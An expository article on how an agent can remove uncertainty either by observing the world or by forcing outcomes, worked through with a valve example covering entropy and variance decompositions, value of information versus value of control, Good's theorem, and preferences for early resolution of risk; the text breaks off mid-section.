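# Removing uncertainty by observing the world versus by making it predictable

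## What are the two ways of removing uncertainty?

An agent is uncertain about an outcome when, as far as it knows, more than one outcome is possible. It can remove that uncertainty by observing the world to find out the answer, or by acting so that only one outcome remains possible. Both make the agent sure, but observing changes only its beliefs, while acting changes the world. The distinction appears in decision theory, economics, information theory, neuroscience and machine learning, usually under different names. A formula that measures only how sure the agent ends up does not capture this distinction.

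*Observing* means removing uncertainty by learning which state the world is in, without changing it. *Forcing* means removing uncertainty by acting so that one outcome, or a narrow range of outcomes, becomes nearly certain. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a study of agents that learn without an externally set task, illustrates both with a goat that has wandered out of view. An agent that wants to be sure where the goat is first finds it, which is observing, and then builds a fence around it, which is forcing.

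Philosophers of mind make a similar distinction using "direction of fit". According to the theory of predictive processing, the brain works to keep its prediction errors small through perception and action. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* pairs perception with a mind-to-world fit (the brain revises its hypothesis) and action with a world-to-mind fit. That pairing is a little too neat, because many actions serve perception. *Active inference goes to school* (Di Paolo, White and colleagues, 2024) divides action into changing the world to match a prediction and sampling the world for information. Walking across a room to read a gauge is an action, but it counts as observing because it doesn't change what the gauge measures.

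### A valve that will be open or shut

Suppose a valve in some plant will be open or shut tomorrow, depending on a timer that somebody set last week. The agent does not know the setting. Tonight it has three options:

- Wait: do nothing.
- Look: read a sensor that shows the timer's setting.
- Fix: weld the valve shut, after which the timer makes no difference.

The agent has, for now, no stake in either position.

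The *state* here is the valve's position tomorrow; write X = 1 for open and X = 0 for shut. The agent's *belief* is the pair of probabilities it gives to the two positions, 1/2 each. If p is the probability of open, the *entropy* of the belief, in bits, is

H(X) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which comes to 1 bit at p = 1/2 and 0 when the agent is sure. The *variance* is p(1 − p), which is 1/4 at p = 1/2 and again 0 when the agent is sure.

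*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) builds on older results in decision theory to argue that keeping two measures is not arbitrary. It defines the uncertainty in a belief as the loss an agent expects when it acts as well as that belief allows, so each way of scoring the agent gives its own measure. If the agent must give a single number and the penalty is the squared error, its best answer is the mean and the expected penalty is the variance. If it must instead give a probability for each outcome, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurs, its best answer is its actual belief and the expected penalty is the entropy.

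*Information gain* is how much an observation is expected to reduce entropy. If the agent chooses Look, it will see "open" or "shut". Either reading reduces its entropy from 1 bit to 0, so the information gain is 1 bit.

### The identities that separate the routes

Let Y stand for whatever the agent observes after it has acted. Under Wait and Fix there is nothing to see, and Y is a constant. All the probabilities below are those the agent holds once it has acted and before it has observed. Then

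H(X) = I(X; Y) + H(X | Y)

or, in words, outcome entropy = information gain + remaining uncertainty. *Remaining uncertainty* is the entropy the agent expects its belief to have at the end. The entropy on the left is the *outcome spread*, the uncertainty as it stands before the agent observes anything.

Information gain is by definition the difference between the other two terms, so the substantive claim is that it can never be negative. For a given reading y, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the updated belief from the earlier one is the sum over x of P(x | y) log₂[P(x | y) / P(x)], which is never below zero. When this is averaged over the readings, the terms in log P(x | y) give −H(X | Y), and the terms in −log P(x) give H(X), because the updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each reading is, add back up to P(x). The average divergence is therefore H(X) − H(X | Y), which is the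 information gain.

The variance splits in the same way:

Var(X) = E[Var(X | Y)] + Var(E[X | Y])

that is, total variance = expected remaining variance + variance of the updated mean. To derive it, write μ for the mean before the reading and m for the mean after it, so that X − μ = (X − m) + (m − μ). Square both sides and average. The cross term drops out: for any one reading, m − μ is a fixed number and X − m averages to zero. What is left is the average squared distance of X from the updated mean, plus the average squared distance of the updated mean from the old one.

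Frankel and Kamenica (2019) explain this resemblance in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*. They proved that whenever a measure of information and a measure of uncertainty come from the same decision problem, the expected fall in uncertainty equals the expected amount of information. Entropy pairs with Kullback–Leibler divergence in this way, and variance with the squared change in the mean, but the measures can't be swapped between pairs. They also show that some natural candidates, such as the Euclidean distance between the old belief and the new one, are not the value of information in any decision problem.

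In the valve example, Look leaves the left-hand side of each identity unchanged and moves the whole amount from one term on the right to the other. Fix reduces the left-hand side to zero, so there is nothing to divide between the terms on the right. The table gives the figures for the three options, as well as for a sensor that is right 90% of the time and a weld that leaves the valve shut with probability 0.95.

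| Option | Outcome spread (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Remaining uncertainty (bits) | Total variance | Variance of updated mean | Expected remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Look | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Fix | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Look, 90% sensor | 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Fix, 95% weld | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.0475 |

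With perfect equipment, Look and Fix both leave zero uncertainty, so an agent that cares only about remaining uncertainty has no reason to prefer either. With the imperfect equipment, it prefers Fix, because the weld leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty and the sensor leaves 0.47. Starting from even odds, a sensor with accuracy q and a weld with reliability q leave the same uncertainty, so the weld does better here only because it is more reliable than the sensor.

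Information gain under Fix is zero because, by convention, the agent measures it from the belief it holds just before the observation, when the weld is already in place. If the agent measured from the start of the evening, welding would appear to yield one bit, although the agent would know no more about the timer than before. Rhinehart and colleagues use the same convention in one of their reward signals, which compares the belief after an observation with the prediction made from the previous state and the action just taken.

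### What observing cannot do

Under Look, the agent's probability that the valve will be shut goes to 1 or 0 with equal chances, so on average it stays at 1/2. For any sensor, the updated belief, averaged over the possible readings, equals the old one. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives this rule its name and illustrates its violation with witch trials in which both fleeing and staying were taken as proof of a woman's guilt. An honest observer cannot expect, before looking, that the observation will shift their belief towards a chosen answer. An agent that welds the valve can expect such a shift, because Fix takes the probability of "shut" to 1 whatever the timer's setting.

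A predictable shift in the average belief is therefore a sign of forcing, and it can reveal cases that entropy misses. If a valve would be open with probability 0.95 and the agent applies the imperfect weld, the valve will instead be shut with probability 0.95. The outcome spread is 0.29 bits before and after, even though the agent has nearly reversed the outcome. Some interference changes neither the average nor the entropy. If the valve is equally likely to be open or shut, and an agent rewires the timer so that "open" now means "shut", the agent has interfered with the valve in every case, but both measures stay the same. Outcome spread measures how predictable the world is, not how much the agent has done to it.

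Observing, unlike forcing, also requires that there already be something to learn and a sensor that can reach it. Suppose a technician will toss a coin tomorrow morning to choose the valve's position. No sensor can show the result tonight, so Look gains nothing, but the weld works just as well.

Machine-learning researchers would call the coin toss *aleatoric* uncertainty, meaning due to chance, and the unread timer *epistemic*, meaning due to missing knowledge. They usually define epistemic uncertainty as the part that enough data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a counterexample about as small as the valve problem. A hidden bit fixes the labels at one location, while at another they are fair coin flips regardless of the bit. All the training data come from the second location, so an agent can collect them forever and still have one full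 bit of uncertainty about the first, which a single reading there would remove. In the plant, this is like an agent studying the logs of the wrong valve. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on both the uncertainty and the kind of data available, and Bickford Smith and colleagues likewise define the reducible part relative to a policy for gathering data. The 1 bit in the Look row therefore depends on both the valve and the sensor.

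It also describes a single reading. If the 90% sensor makes its errors independently, a second reading reduces the remaining uncertainty from 0.47 bits to 0.26, just below what the imperfect weld leaves. For a noisy hidden bit of this kind, Young proves an upper bound on the reducible uncertainty that is multiplied by a constant with each reading. The constant is 0.6 when one reading in ten is wrong. In practice, which route leaves less uncertainty can depend on how many readings the agent has time to take.

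An agent can use both. If it applies the 95% weld and then reads the valve with a 90% sensor, the weld leaves 0.29 bits of entropy, and the sensor removes 0.12 of those on average, leaving 0.17. This is much less than the 0.53 bits the sensor removed before, because the weld has already made most of its readings predictable. If the sensor shows "open", the probability that the valve is open rises from 0.05 to 0.32, and the agent's entropy rises from 0.29 bits to 0.91. Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that particular data can increase uncertainty in this way, although observing never increases it on average for an agent that updates correctly.

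### Hiding

An agent can also make its experience predictable by *hiding*, which means avoiding surprising observations without learning about the world (observing) or changing it (forcing). Suppose a lamp on the agent's desk will light tomorrow if the valve is open, and the agent unplugs it tonight. The lamp will stay dark whether or not the valve is open, so nothing the agent sees tomorrow will surprise it. The valve is still as uncertain as before, with a spread of 1 bit, a gain of 0 and a remaining uncertainty of 1, the same values as in the Wait row.

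What hiding lowers is the entropy of the agent's observations, O, and the connection between that and the state is an inequality:

H(X) ≤ H(O) + H(X | O)

If the observations leave little doubt about the state, the last term is small, and predictable observations imply a predictable state. *Embodied inference and spatial cognition* makes this an explicit condition in its account of how organisms keep their surroundings within bounds by controlling what they sense. Unplugging the lamp breaks this condition. H(O) falls to 0, but H(X | O) is a full bit. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and co-workers argued that the entropy of sensory observations bounds the entropy of the hidden states behind them. Rhinehart and colleagues raise a related objection: the proof assumes a smooth one-to-one correspondence between states and observations, which no agent with a limited field of view has. The objection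 seems decisive for any agent that can turn away from things.

Neuroscientists call this difficulty the dark-room problem. If brains exist to minimise surprise, why don't animals find a dark, unchanging room and stay there? Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debated the problem as a three-way conversation in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*. Thornton argued that an agent that measures surprise only by the frequencies of its sensory data does best to block out the data altogether. Friston answered that surprise is always relative to a model, so a creature whose model predicts a rich, stimulating environment will find the dark room surprising and leave. Clark largely agreed but worried that the principle is flexible enough to fit almost any way of life.

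In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) replied to a later version of the problem, raised by Sun and Firestone. They argued that an agent that minimises its prediction error over a long horizon has reason to gather information now, even if this increases its error in the short run. Sun and Firestone had objected that people also ride rollercoasters and read poetry, with no evident long-run benefit. Seth and colleagues allow that their approach may not extend to the details of such cases.

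Both replies help explain which agents would hide in the room. An agent will leave if its expectations make the room surprising, or if it plans far enough ahead. An agent rewarded for unsurprising observations may well stay if nothing in its model makes the room surprising, and some trained agents do stay.

### Observations that disturb

Observing, as defined, must leave the state unchanged, but some real instruments change it. Suppose the sensor is a probe that has to touch the valve, and in half the cases where the valve would have been open, the touch knocks it shut for good. The probe then shows the resulting position without error, so the agent ends up certain and a whole bit of uncertainty is gone. But the valve will now be shut with probability 3/4, so the outcome spread is 0.81 bits. The probe's interference removed the other 0.19 bits, and the reading removed the remaining 0.81.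 The same subtraction works for any action followed by an observation. The fall in spread, compared with waiting, counts as forcing, and the information gain counts as observing. As with the rewired timer, the agent may have changed the world even when the forcing column shows zero.

A disturbance can also increase uncertainty, which makes the forcing share negative. Suppose the agent starts with the imperfect weld and 0.29 bits of uncertainty. It kicks the valve, which breaks the weld and leaves the position at even odds, and then reads the position with the 90% sensor. The reading yields 0.53 bits of information, far more than the agent could have gained by leaving the valve alone, but 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, more than it began with. Rhinehart and colleagues note that an agent rewarded for information gain may set off chaotic events that it only partly understands, and so learn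 more than it would by standing still, yet become less certain. The convention of counting from just before the observation excludes forcing from information gain, but it also credits the agent for removing uncertainty that it created.

### Questions an agent settles by deciding

Now suppose there is no timer, and the agent will turn the valve by hand tomorrow. Tonight it is undecided and gives each position probability 1/2. Once it decides on "shut", it is sure the valve will be shut, even though it has neither read a sensor nor touched the valve.

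*Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes *state entropy*, the ordinary kind, from *control entropy*, the uncertainty about which plan an agent is following. Control entropy has the same form but uses probabilities of plans. The decision reduces the agent's control entropy from 1 bit to 0. Since the valve's position follows from the plan, the state entropy also falls to 0.

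This decision is best classed as forcing. The agent received no reading, and its average belief did not have to stay at 1/2, because it could settle on "shut" whatever odds it had given beforehand. For a colleague who hears about the decision, the same event is an observation that provides 1 bit of information.

Even if the agent's preferences had already fixed what it would decide, its deliberation did more than reveal the answer, because the outcome depended on it. If the agent had concluded otherwise, the valve would be open tomorrow, whereas a different reading on the sensor would not have changed the timer. This is true even if every step of the deliberation was predictable, and a colleague who knew the agent's preferences well enough could have predicted its decision.

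An agent can also observe itself. If it recalls that it shut the valve on nine of the last ten such days, it may put the probability of "shut" at 0.9, which leaves 0.47 bits for the decision to remove. If the agent carries out its decision only 95 times in 100, 0.29 bits remain, the same as with the imperfect weld.

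## What are observing and forcing worth to an agent with an ordinary goal?

So far the agent has had no stake in the valve's position, so certainty was the only thing to compare. Suppose it now has to commit to one of two plans for tomorrow. Plan A yields 10 if the valve is open, Plan B yields 4 if it is shut, and each yields nothing otherwise. The agent maximises its *expected utility*, which for now is its average payoff, weighted by the probabilities.

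If the agent acts blind, it follows plan A, which pays 5 on average, while plan B pays 2. If it looks first, it can follow A when the valve is open and B when the valve is shut, and it expects 7. If it forces the valve open, it follows A and gets 10. If it forces the valve shut, as the weld does, it follows B and gets 4. The agent is then sure of the valve's state but worse off than if it had acted blind.

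In decision analysis, the *value of information* is the most an agent should pay to observe a variable before it decides, and the *value of control* is the most it should pay to have the variable set to whatever value suits it best. O’Reilly's *How Much Is It Worth to Know?* gives the traditional illustrations, which are a clairvoyant who answers one question for a fee and a wizard who performs one miracle. According to *Agent Incentives* (2021), Ronald Howard defined the value of information in 1966, and Ross Shachter, James Matheson and David Heckerman developed the value of control from 1986 onwards. For the valve, the value of information is 7 − 5 = 2 and the value of control is 10 − 5 = 5. The value of control is the same whether or not the agent can reach the valve, so *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) separates what an agent would like to control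 from what it has an incentive to control.

Entropy cannot measure these values because, as Ezawa (2013) notes in *Value of Evidence on Influence Diagrams*, it depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes and ignores what they are worth. A sensor that is right 90% of the time raises the agent's expected payoff from 5 to 6.3. A sensor that is right 70% of the time still yields 0.12 bits of information but is worth nothing, because plan A has the higher expected payoff even after a reading of "shut" (3, against 2.8 for B).

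### Why free control is worth at least as much as free information

Write u(a, x) for the payoff of plan a when the valve is in position x, and m(x) for the payoff of the best plan once the position is known. Here m(open) = 10 and m(shut) = 4. Then

blind = maxₐ Σₓ P(x) u(a, x)

look = Σₓ P(x) m(x)

force = maxₓ m(x)

Let a* be the plan the agent would follow blind. An agent that knows the position can still follow a*, so m(x) is at least u(a*, x) at every position, and averaging over positions shows that looking is worth at least as much as acting blind. An average also never exceeds the largest of the numbers in it, so forcing is worth at least as much as looking. Subtracting the blind payoff from each gives

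value of control ≥ value of information ≥ 0

Ezawa reaches the same order by valuing each outcome separately, as m(x) minus the blind payoff. For the valve, "open" is worth +5 and "shut" is worth −1. The value of information is the average of these values, and the value of control is the largest of them. The −1 means something different for observing and for forcing. To an agent that observes, a reading of "shut" is bad news, but the reading did not cause the bad outcome, and it lets the agent get 4 where plan A would have yielded nothing. An agent that forces the valve shut causes the bad outcome.

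Ezawa also works through a 1990 example of Matheson's. A space agency can send a lander to Mars or to Venus, and either mission succeeds with probability 0.6. The Mars mission is worth 50 if it succeeds and 10 if it fails, while the Venus mission is worth 100 or −10. Without more information, the agency picks Venus, which has an expected value of 56. Knowing in advance whether the mission will succeed is worth 8, because the agency can switch to Mars when the mission is going to fail. Being able to guarantee success is worth 44.

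Observing the valve has no value when the same plan is best in every position, but forcing it can still help. Without plan B, the agent would follow plan A whatever it learned, yet forcing the valve open would raise its expected payoff from 5 to 10. O'Reilly holds that neither information nor control has any value unless the agent is willing to change its decision, but that is true only of information.

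Forcing is worth more than looking only because the agent can do better in some positions than in others. When m(x) is the same in every position, the two are worth the same. For example, if the agent wins 10 for guessing the position correctly, looking and forcing are both worth 10.

### When the order reverses

The proof assumes that both routes are free, that the agent can set any position it likes, that setting the valve has no side effects, and that looking changes only what the agent knows. The simplest way to change the ranking is to add costs. Forcing the valve open beats looking only if it costs less than 3 more than looking does. If looking costs 0.5 and forcing costs 4, the agent nets 6.5 by looking and 6 by forcing. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that a cost-free ability can by definition never be a disadvantage, but a longer list of options takes more deliberation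 and can make others resentful.

Forcing is worth less when the agent's control is limited or unreliable. If its equipment can only weld the valve shut, forcing gets 4. Looking gets more than that whenever the valve might be open, because its expected payoff is a weighted average of 10 and 4. *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations* treats observing and controlling as two kinds of intervention, either of which can vary in quality. Suppose plan A loses 100 when the valve is shut. Forcing the valve open is still worth 10 if the method never fails, but only 4.5 if it works 95% of the time, which is less than the 7 from a perfect reading. A sensor with the same error rate is worth 4.15, slightly less than the unreliable forcing.

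Side effects are harder to value. Shachter and Heckerman (2016), in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, call an intervention on a variable direct if all its other effects pass through that variable. Their example of an intervention that is not direct comes from the horror story of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for wealth and receives it through the death of his son. He wanted to change only his wealth, and the value of control measures only the worth of that change.

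Control can also be worth less than information when the variable indicates what the agent cares about but doesn't cause it. Suppose whoever set the timer chose "open" exactly when a tank upstream would be full, and plan A needs a full tank as well as an open valve. The agent can still expect 7 if it looks first, because a reading of "open" means the tank will be full. But forcing the valve open doesn't fill the tank, so plan A is still worth only 5. Information is therefore still worth 2, and control is now worth nothing.

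Shachter and Heckerman make a similar point about income tax. Choosing to pay no tax is quite different from learning that you will pay none, which may well mean you have lost your job. They also consider a company that sets its stock levels by a sales forecast. Forcing the forecast to read "highest demand" is worthless, since the company can then no longer learn anything about demand from it. Controlling the forecast's quality does have value, at most as much as clairvoyance about demand.

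*The Value of Information and Control*, part of a textbook on artificial intelligence, gives a numerical example in which an agent must decide whether to call for help about a possible fire. It can check for smoke first, at some loss of utility. Its expected utility is −22.6. If it controls the smoke without knowing whether there is a fire, this falls to −23.2, because the smoke no longer indicates fire. If it also observes the fire, its expected utility rises to −2.0, but the gain comes from observing the fire. The textbook's rule is that controlling a variable is never a disadvantage if the agent also observes whatever would otherwise have determined it.

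### Good's theorem and its exceptions

The first half of the proof, that looking is never worth less than acting without looking, is a case of Good's theorem. I. J. Good published it in 1967 to answer the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should bother to make new observations. Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version in the 1920s, in the manuscript of *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) identifies a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as another forerunner.

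Good's version covers noisy observations as well as perfect ones. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, explain it with a government that wants to maximise total income. It can impose one tax regime on the whole country or give each state the regime that suits it best. Tailoring the regimes never yields less, because it does at least as well in every state. Each possible reading corresponds to a state. An agent that observes can choose the best plan for each reading, while an agent that acts without observing must follow one plan for all of them.

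Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* lists the argument's assumptions. The observation must not affect the thing observed, as lighting a match to check that it is dry does. The agent must also be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best plan. An agent that expects to misread the evidence, or to act perversely on it, has reason not to look.

Stranger exceptions come from *Newcomb's problem*. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in an opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would also take a transparent box holding a thousand. An agent that follows *evidential decision theory* values an act by how good the outcome is likely to be given that it performs the act, so it takes only the opaque box. Suppose the agent may look inside the opaque box first, and the predictor is just as reliable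 about agents who may look. Skyrms explains that an evidential agent will refuse. Whatever it saw, it would then take both boxes, and agents who take both usually find the opaque one empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box unseen is worth $990,000, while looking and then taking both is worth $11,000. The agent would therefore pay up to $979,000 to avoid looking, even though looking is free.

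Under *causal decision theory*, an agent values an act only by what it would bring about. Skyrms argued that Good's theorem holds for causal agents, provided that the observation changes neither how much they value the outcomes nor what they expect each act to do in a given state. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* disputes this with a case in which an agent can look out of the window to check the weather, which has no bearing on its payoff. If a predictor predicted that the agent would look, it put $1 in a black box and nothing in a white one. Otherwise it put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black. An agent that thinks the two predictions equally likely, and doesn't look, takes the white box and expects $1. If it looks, it becomes confident that the predictor foresaw this, so it takes the black box, which by its earlier odds is worth only 50 cents. Looking is evidence about the prediction,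 but a causal agent ignores that evidence when it values looking, because looking cannot change what is already in the boxes.

All these cases depend on someone having predicted the agent's behaviour and arranged the payoffs accordingly. None of them applies if the person who set the valve's timer last week didn't consider whether anyone would read it.

Ahmed and Salow's exceptions don't require a predictor. In one, the agent can look at a clock with a single hand and 60 unmarked positions, but can read it only to within one position. The agent is offered a bet that the position is odd and a bet that it is even, each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar if it wins. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 possible. Two of these are even, so the agent bets on even and loses. The same happens wherever the hand is, so the agent would do better not to look and not to bet. The example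 works only if the agent cannot tell exactly what its evidence is, since otherwise it could work out that the hand is at the middle of the three positions. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence can be like that.

Their other exception concerns people who prefer a sure million dollars to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million and an 89% chance of one million, but prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Many people have these preferences, but no expected-utility maximiser can. In both choices, the two options differ only in the same 11% of cases. If such a person learns that one of those cases has come up, the two choices become identical, so they will abandon their original preference in at least one of them. By their earlier judgement, they would have done better not to find out. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, find that the theorem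 also fails for agents with imprecise beliefs, under the plausible existing decision theories for such agents.

Ahmed and Salow propose a weaker principle that holds in both of their own cases: an agent should make its action depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so without giving anything up. This can't hurt, because doing the same thing whatever the answer is counts as one way of depending on it. The agent also doesn't need to learn anything. If a relay connected to the timer carries out plan A when the setting is "open" and plan B when it is "shut", the agent expects 7, just as if it had looked, while its uncertainty stays at 1 bit. Looking was valuable because it matched the plan to the state, and the certainty was a by-product.

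### Risk aversion

An agent is *risk-averse* if it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. In expected-utility theory, this means its utility is a concave function of its payoff, so each extra unit of payoff adds less utility than the one before. Suppose the agent's utility is the square root of its payoff. Acting blind on plan A is then worth only as much to it as a sure payoff of 2.5. The table shows the most payoff it would give up for each option, next to the most a risk-neutral agent would give up.

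| Option | Expected payoff | Most a risk-neutral agent would pay | Most the risk-averse agent would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look first | 7 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Force open | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Force shut | 4 | 0 | 1.5 |

The order of control and information is the same, since the proof works for any utilities. But the agent will now pay to have the valve welded shut, even though this lowers its expected payoff from 5 to 4, because a sure 4 is better for it than an even chance of 10 or nothing. Looking has become more valuable too, since it protects the agent from ending up with nothing. (The fees have to come out of the payoffs, which makes the agent poorer and more averse to risk. Shachter and Heckerman avoid this complication by assuming that utility is either the payoff itself or an exponential function of it.)

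To isolate what forcing adds, suppose plan B is unavailable and the agent can jam the valve half open, so that plan A yields exactly 5. The expected payoff is the same as when the agent acts blind, so a risk-neutral agent would give up nothing for this. The risk-averse agent would give up 2.5, or half of its expected payoff. That share is its *risk premium*, the part of its consumption it would give up to replace a risk with a sure amount. Looking is worth nothing to either agent, because with only one plan left it can't change what the agent does. It could still be worth something to an agent that cares about when it finds out, but these utilities don't include that preference.

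## Does wanting uncertainty resolved early favour observing or forcing?

Some agents care when they learn an outcome, even if they can do nothing with the news. *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?* (Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki, 2014) gives an example. Your consumption is certain in periods 0 and 1, and a fair coin then fixes it at a high or low level for good. Would you rather have the coin tossed in period 1 or in period 2? An early toss doesn't help you plan, because the coin decides what you consume, not what you earn.

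The agent with square-root utility in the previous section would not care whether the toss came early or late. Its utility is *additive*, meaning that the agent adds up the utility of each period and averages over the outcomes. If c is consumption now, C is the uncertain consumption later, and u is the utility of one period, then a late toss is worth u(c) + E[u(C)] and an early toss is worth E[u(c) + u(C)]. These are equal because c is the same in every outcome.

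Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, gave axioms for agents that do distinguish between lotteries by when they resolve. No single utility function over the sequence of payoffs can represent the choices of such an agent. Instead it works backwards from the last period. At each step it replaces the uncertain future with a *certainty equivalent*, the sure value it would accept in exchange, and combines this with what it consumes now. Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, writes the rule as

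V(now) = u(c) + β f⁻¹(E[f(V(next))])

where β is a discount factor and the curve f expresses the agent's attitude to risk about the whole of its future. If f is a straight line, it cancels out and the additive model returns.

### An agent that pays for useless news

Suppose the agent consumes 1 tonight. Tomorrow it will consume 3 if the valve is open and 1 if it is shut, and the two are equally likely. The agent adds consumption over the two periods without discounting, and it values a risk at the harmonic mean of the possible values, which is 1 divided by the average of their reciprocals. In Stanca's formula, u(c) = c, β = 1 and f(v) = −1/v.

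If the agent waits until tomorrow to find out, it values tomorrow's gamble between 1 and 3 at 1/(½ · 1 + ½ · ⅓) = 1.5, and adding tonight's 1 gives 2.5. If it reads the sensor before it consumes anything, it faces a gamble between totals of 2 and 4, which it values at 1/(½ · ½ + ½ · ¼) = 2.67. The second value is higher because the harmonic mean penalises proportional gaps, and adding tonight's 1 to both outcomes reduces their ratio from 3 to 2. The agent therefore values the early reading, although it changes neither the odds nor the amounts.

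| Option | Consumption tomorrow | Value | Share of consumption the agent would give up for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 or 3, known tomorrow | 2.5 | 0 |
| Look | 1 or 3, known tonight | 2.67 | 6.25% |
| Jam half open | 2 | 3 | 16.7% |
| Weld open | 3 | 4 | 37.5% |
| Weld shut | 1 | 2 | None (it would need 25% more) |

Scaling consumption in both periods scales these values by the same factor, so the share in the last column is 1 − 2.5/(the option's value). For Look, this share is the *timing premium*, the share of consumption the agent would give up to have the same risk resolve early. For the half-open valve, which guarantees the average, the share is the risk premium.

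The two premiums overlap. Jamming the valve half open resolves the uncertainty tonight, so the agent benefits from early resolution as well as from having no risk. Its value rises from 2.5 to 2.67 because the risk resolves early, and from 2.67 to 3 because the risk disappears. The 16.7% premium covers both steps, so adding the 6.25% premium to it would count the first step twice.

The agent prefers to learn its consumption early, but it would rather wait to find out than weld the valve shut, because that guarantees the worst outcome.

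An additive agent with utility −1/c is just as averse to tomorrow's risk as this agent, since it too would swap the gamble for a sure 1.5, but it doesn't care when the uncertainty is resolved. Both agents would rather force the valve than wait if forcing guarantees more than 1.5 tomorrow. When a free sensor is available, the additive agent still forces the valve for any guaranteed level above 1.5, but the agent that prefers early news requires more than 1.67. In this example, wanting uncertainty resolved early favours observing, because it makes looking more attractive without changing the choice between forcing and waiting.

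Forcing also reduces how much consumption the agent will give up for early news. Suppose it tries to weld the valve open, and the valve ends up open with probability 0.95. Finding out tonight whether the weld has held is then worth 2.2% of its consumption, compared with 6.25% when the odds were even.

### When an agent prefers early resolution

Economists mostly use a version of these preferences from Epstein and Zin (1989), in *Substitution, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Consumption and Asset Returns*, which extended Kreps and Porteus's lotteries to an infinite horizon. Writing U for the agent's utility from period t onwards, it is

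Uₜ^ρ = (1 − β) cₜ^ρ + β [Eₜ(Uₜ₊₁^α)]^(ρ/α)

*Relative risk aversion*, 1 − α, measures how much the agent dislikes proportional gaps between possible outcomes. The *elasticity of intertemporal substitution*, 1/(1 − ρ), measures how readily the agent moves consumption between periods. If the elasticity is 1.5, a 1% change in the price of next year's consumption relative to this year's changes the ratio of the two amounts by about 1.5%. The inverse of this elasticity, 1 − ρ, therefore measures how much the agent dislikes uneven consumption over time.

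The agent prefers early resolution exactly when its relative risk aversion exceeds the inverse of its elasticity. When the elasticity is above 1, we can show this by measuring utility as V = U^ρ, which adds up across periods. In these units, f is a power function with exponent α/ρ (apart from a constant), so its relative risk aversion is 1 − α/ρ. This is positive exactly when α is less than ρ, which is the same condition, and the agent then still dislikes proportional gaps in V. An early toss adds the same current amount to every outcome before the agent values the risk, which narrows the proportional gaps, as when 1 and 3 became 2 and 4.

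The harmonic-mean agent is a limiting case with a relative risk aversion of 2 and an infinite elasticity, whose inverse is 0. In the additive model with power utility, α equals ρ, so the same number describes aversion to risk and aversion to variation over time, and the agent is indifferent to when uncertainty is resolved. Conversely, Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, cite Kreps and Porteus's proof that any agent of their type that is indifferent to timing must be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. An economist who uses these preferences to separate risk aversion from smoothing over time therefore also introduces a preference for early or late news, whether or not they want one.

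Some agents prefer late news, such as one that swaps the two rules by averaging over outcomes and taking the harmonic mean over periods. Its relative risk aversion is 0 and its elasticity is 1/2. If it waits, it expects 2 tomorrow, and the harmonic mean of 1 and 2 is 1.33. If it looks, it learns that it will get either 1 and 1, worth 1, or 1 and 3, worth 1.5, for an average of 1.25. It would give up 6.25% of its consumption to avoid the sensor. Jamming the valve half open is worth 1.33, the same as waiting, even though the agent then knows tonight what it will consume tomorrow. So an agent that prefers late news need not object to certainty, and this one would rather force the average than look.

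### News that comes from making outcomes persist

An agent can also learn outcomes early by making the future repeat the present. Suppose the timer sets the valve independently on each of two days, and the agent consumes 1 or 3 each day. If the agent locked the valve so that its position on the second day always matched the first, the first day's position would reveal both, and the outcome spread over the two days would fall from 2 bits to 1.

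The harmonic-mean agent refuses the lock. When the days are independent, it values the second day at 1.5, so it faces a gamble between 2.5 and 4.5, worth 3.21. With the lock, it faces a gamble between 2 and 6, worth 3. The lock means that a bad first day guarantees a bad second day, and this outweighs the benefit of knowing sooner. If a sensor instead shows both days' settings in advance, the agent learns both outcomes early without the lock, and the two days are worth 3.43.

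Stanca studies this trade-off between information and hedging. The central theorem concerns agents that prefer early resolution regardless of how patient they are or how they value consumption within a period. These agents dislike persistent risks exactly when f is concave and its relative risk aversion never falls as the total rises. Epstein and Zin's preferences meet this condition when risk aversion exceeds the inverse of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. An agent with such preferences likes to know things early but has a reason to reject some kinds of predictability.

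### How large the premiums are

Epstein and colleagues asked whether the preferences economists use to explain asset prices imply believable timing premiums. They used a 2004 model by Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron, in which consumption growth has a small component that persists for years. An agent in this model learns its consumption month by month. They imagined offering to resolve all its lifetime risk next month in return for a fixed share of its consumption now and in every later period. The agent cannot use what it learns.

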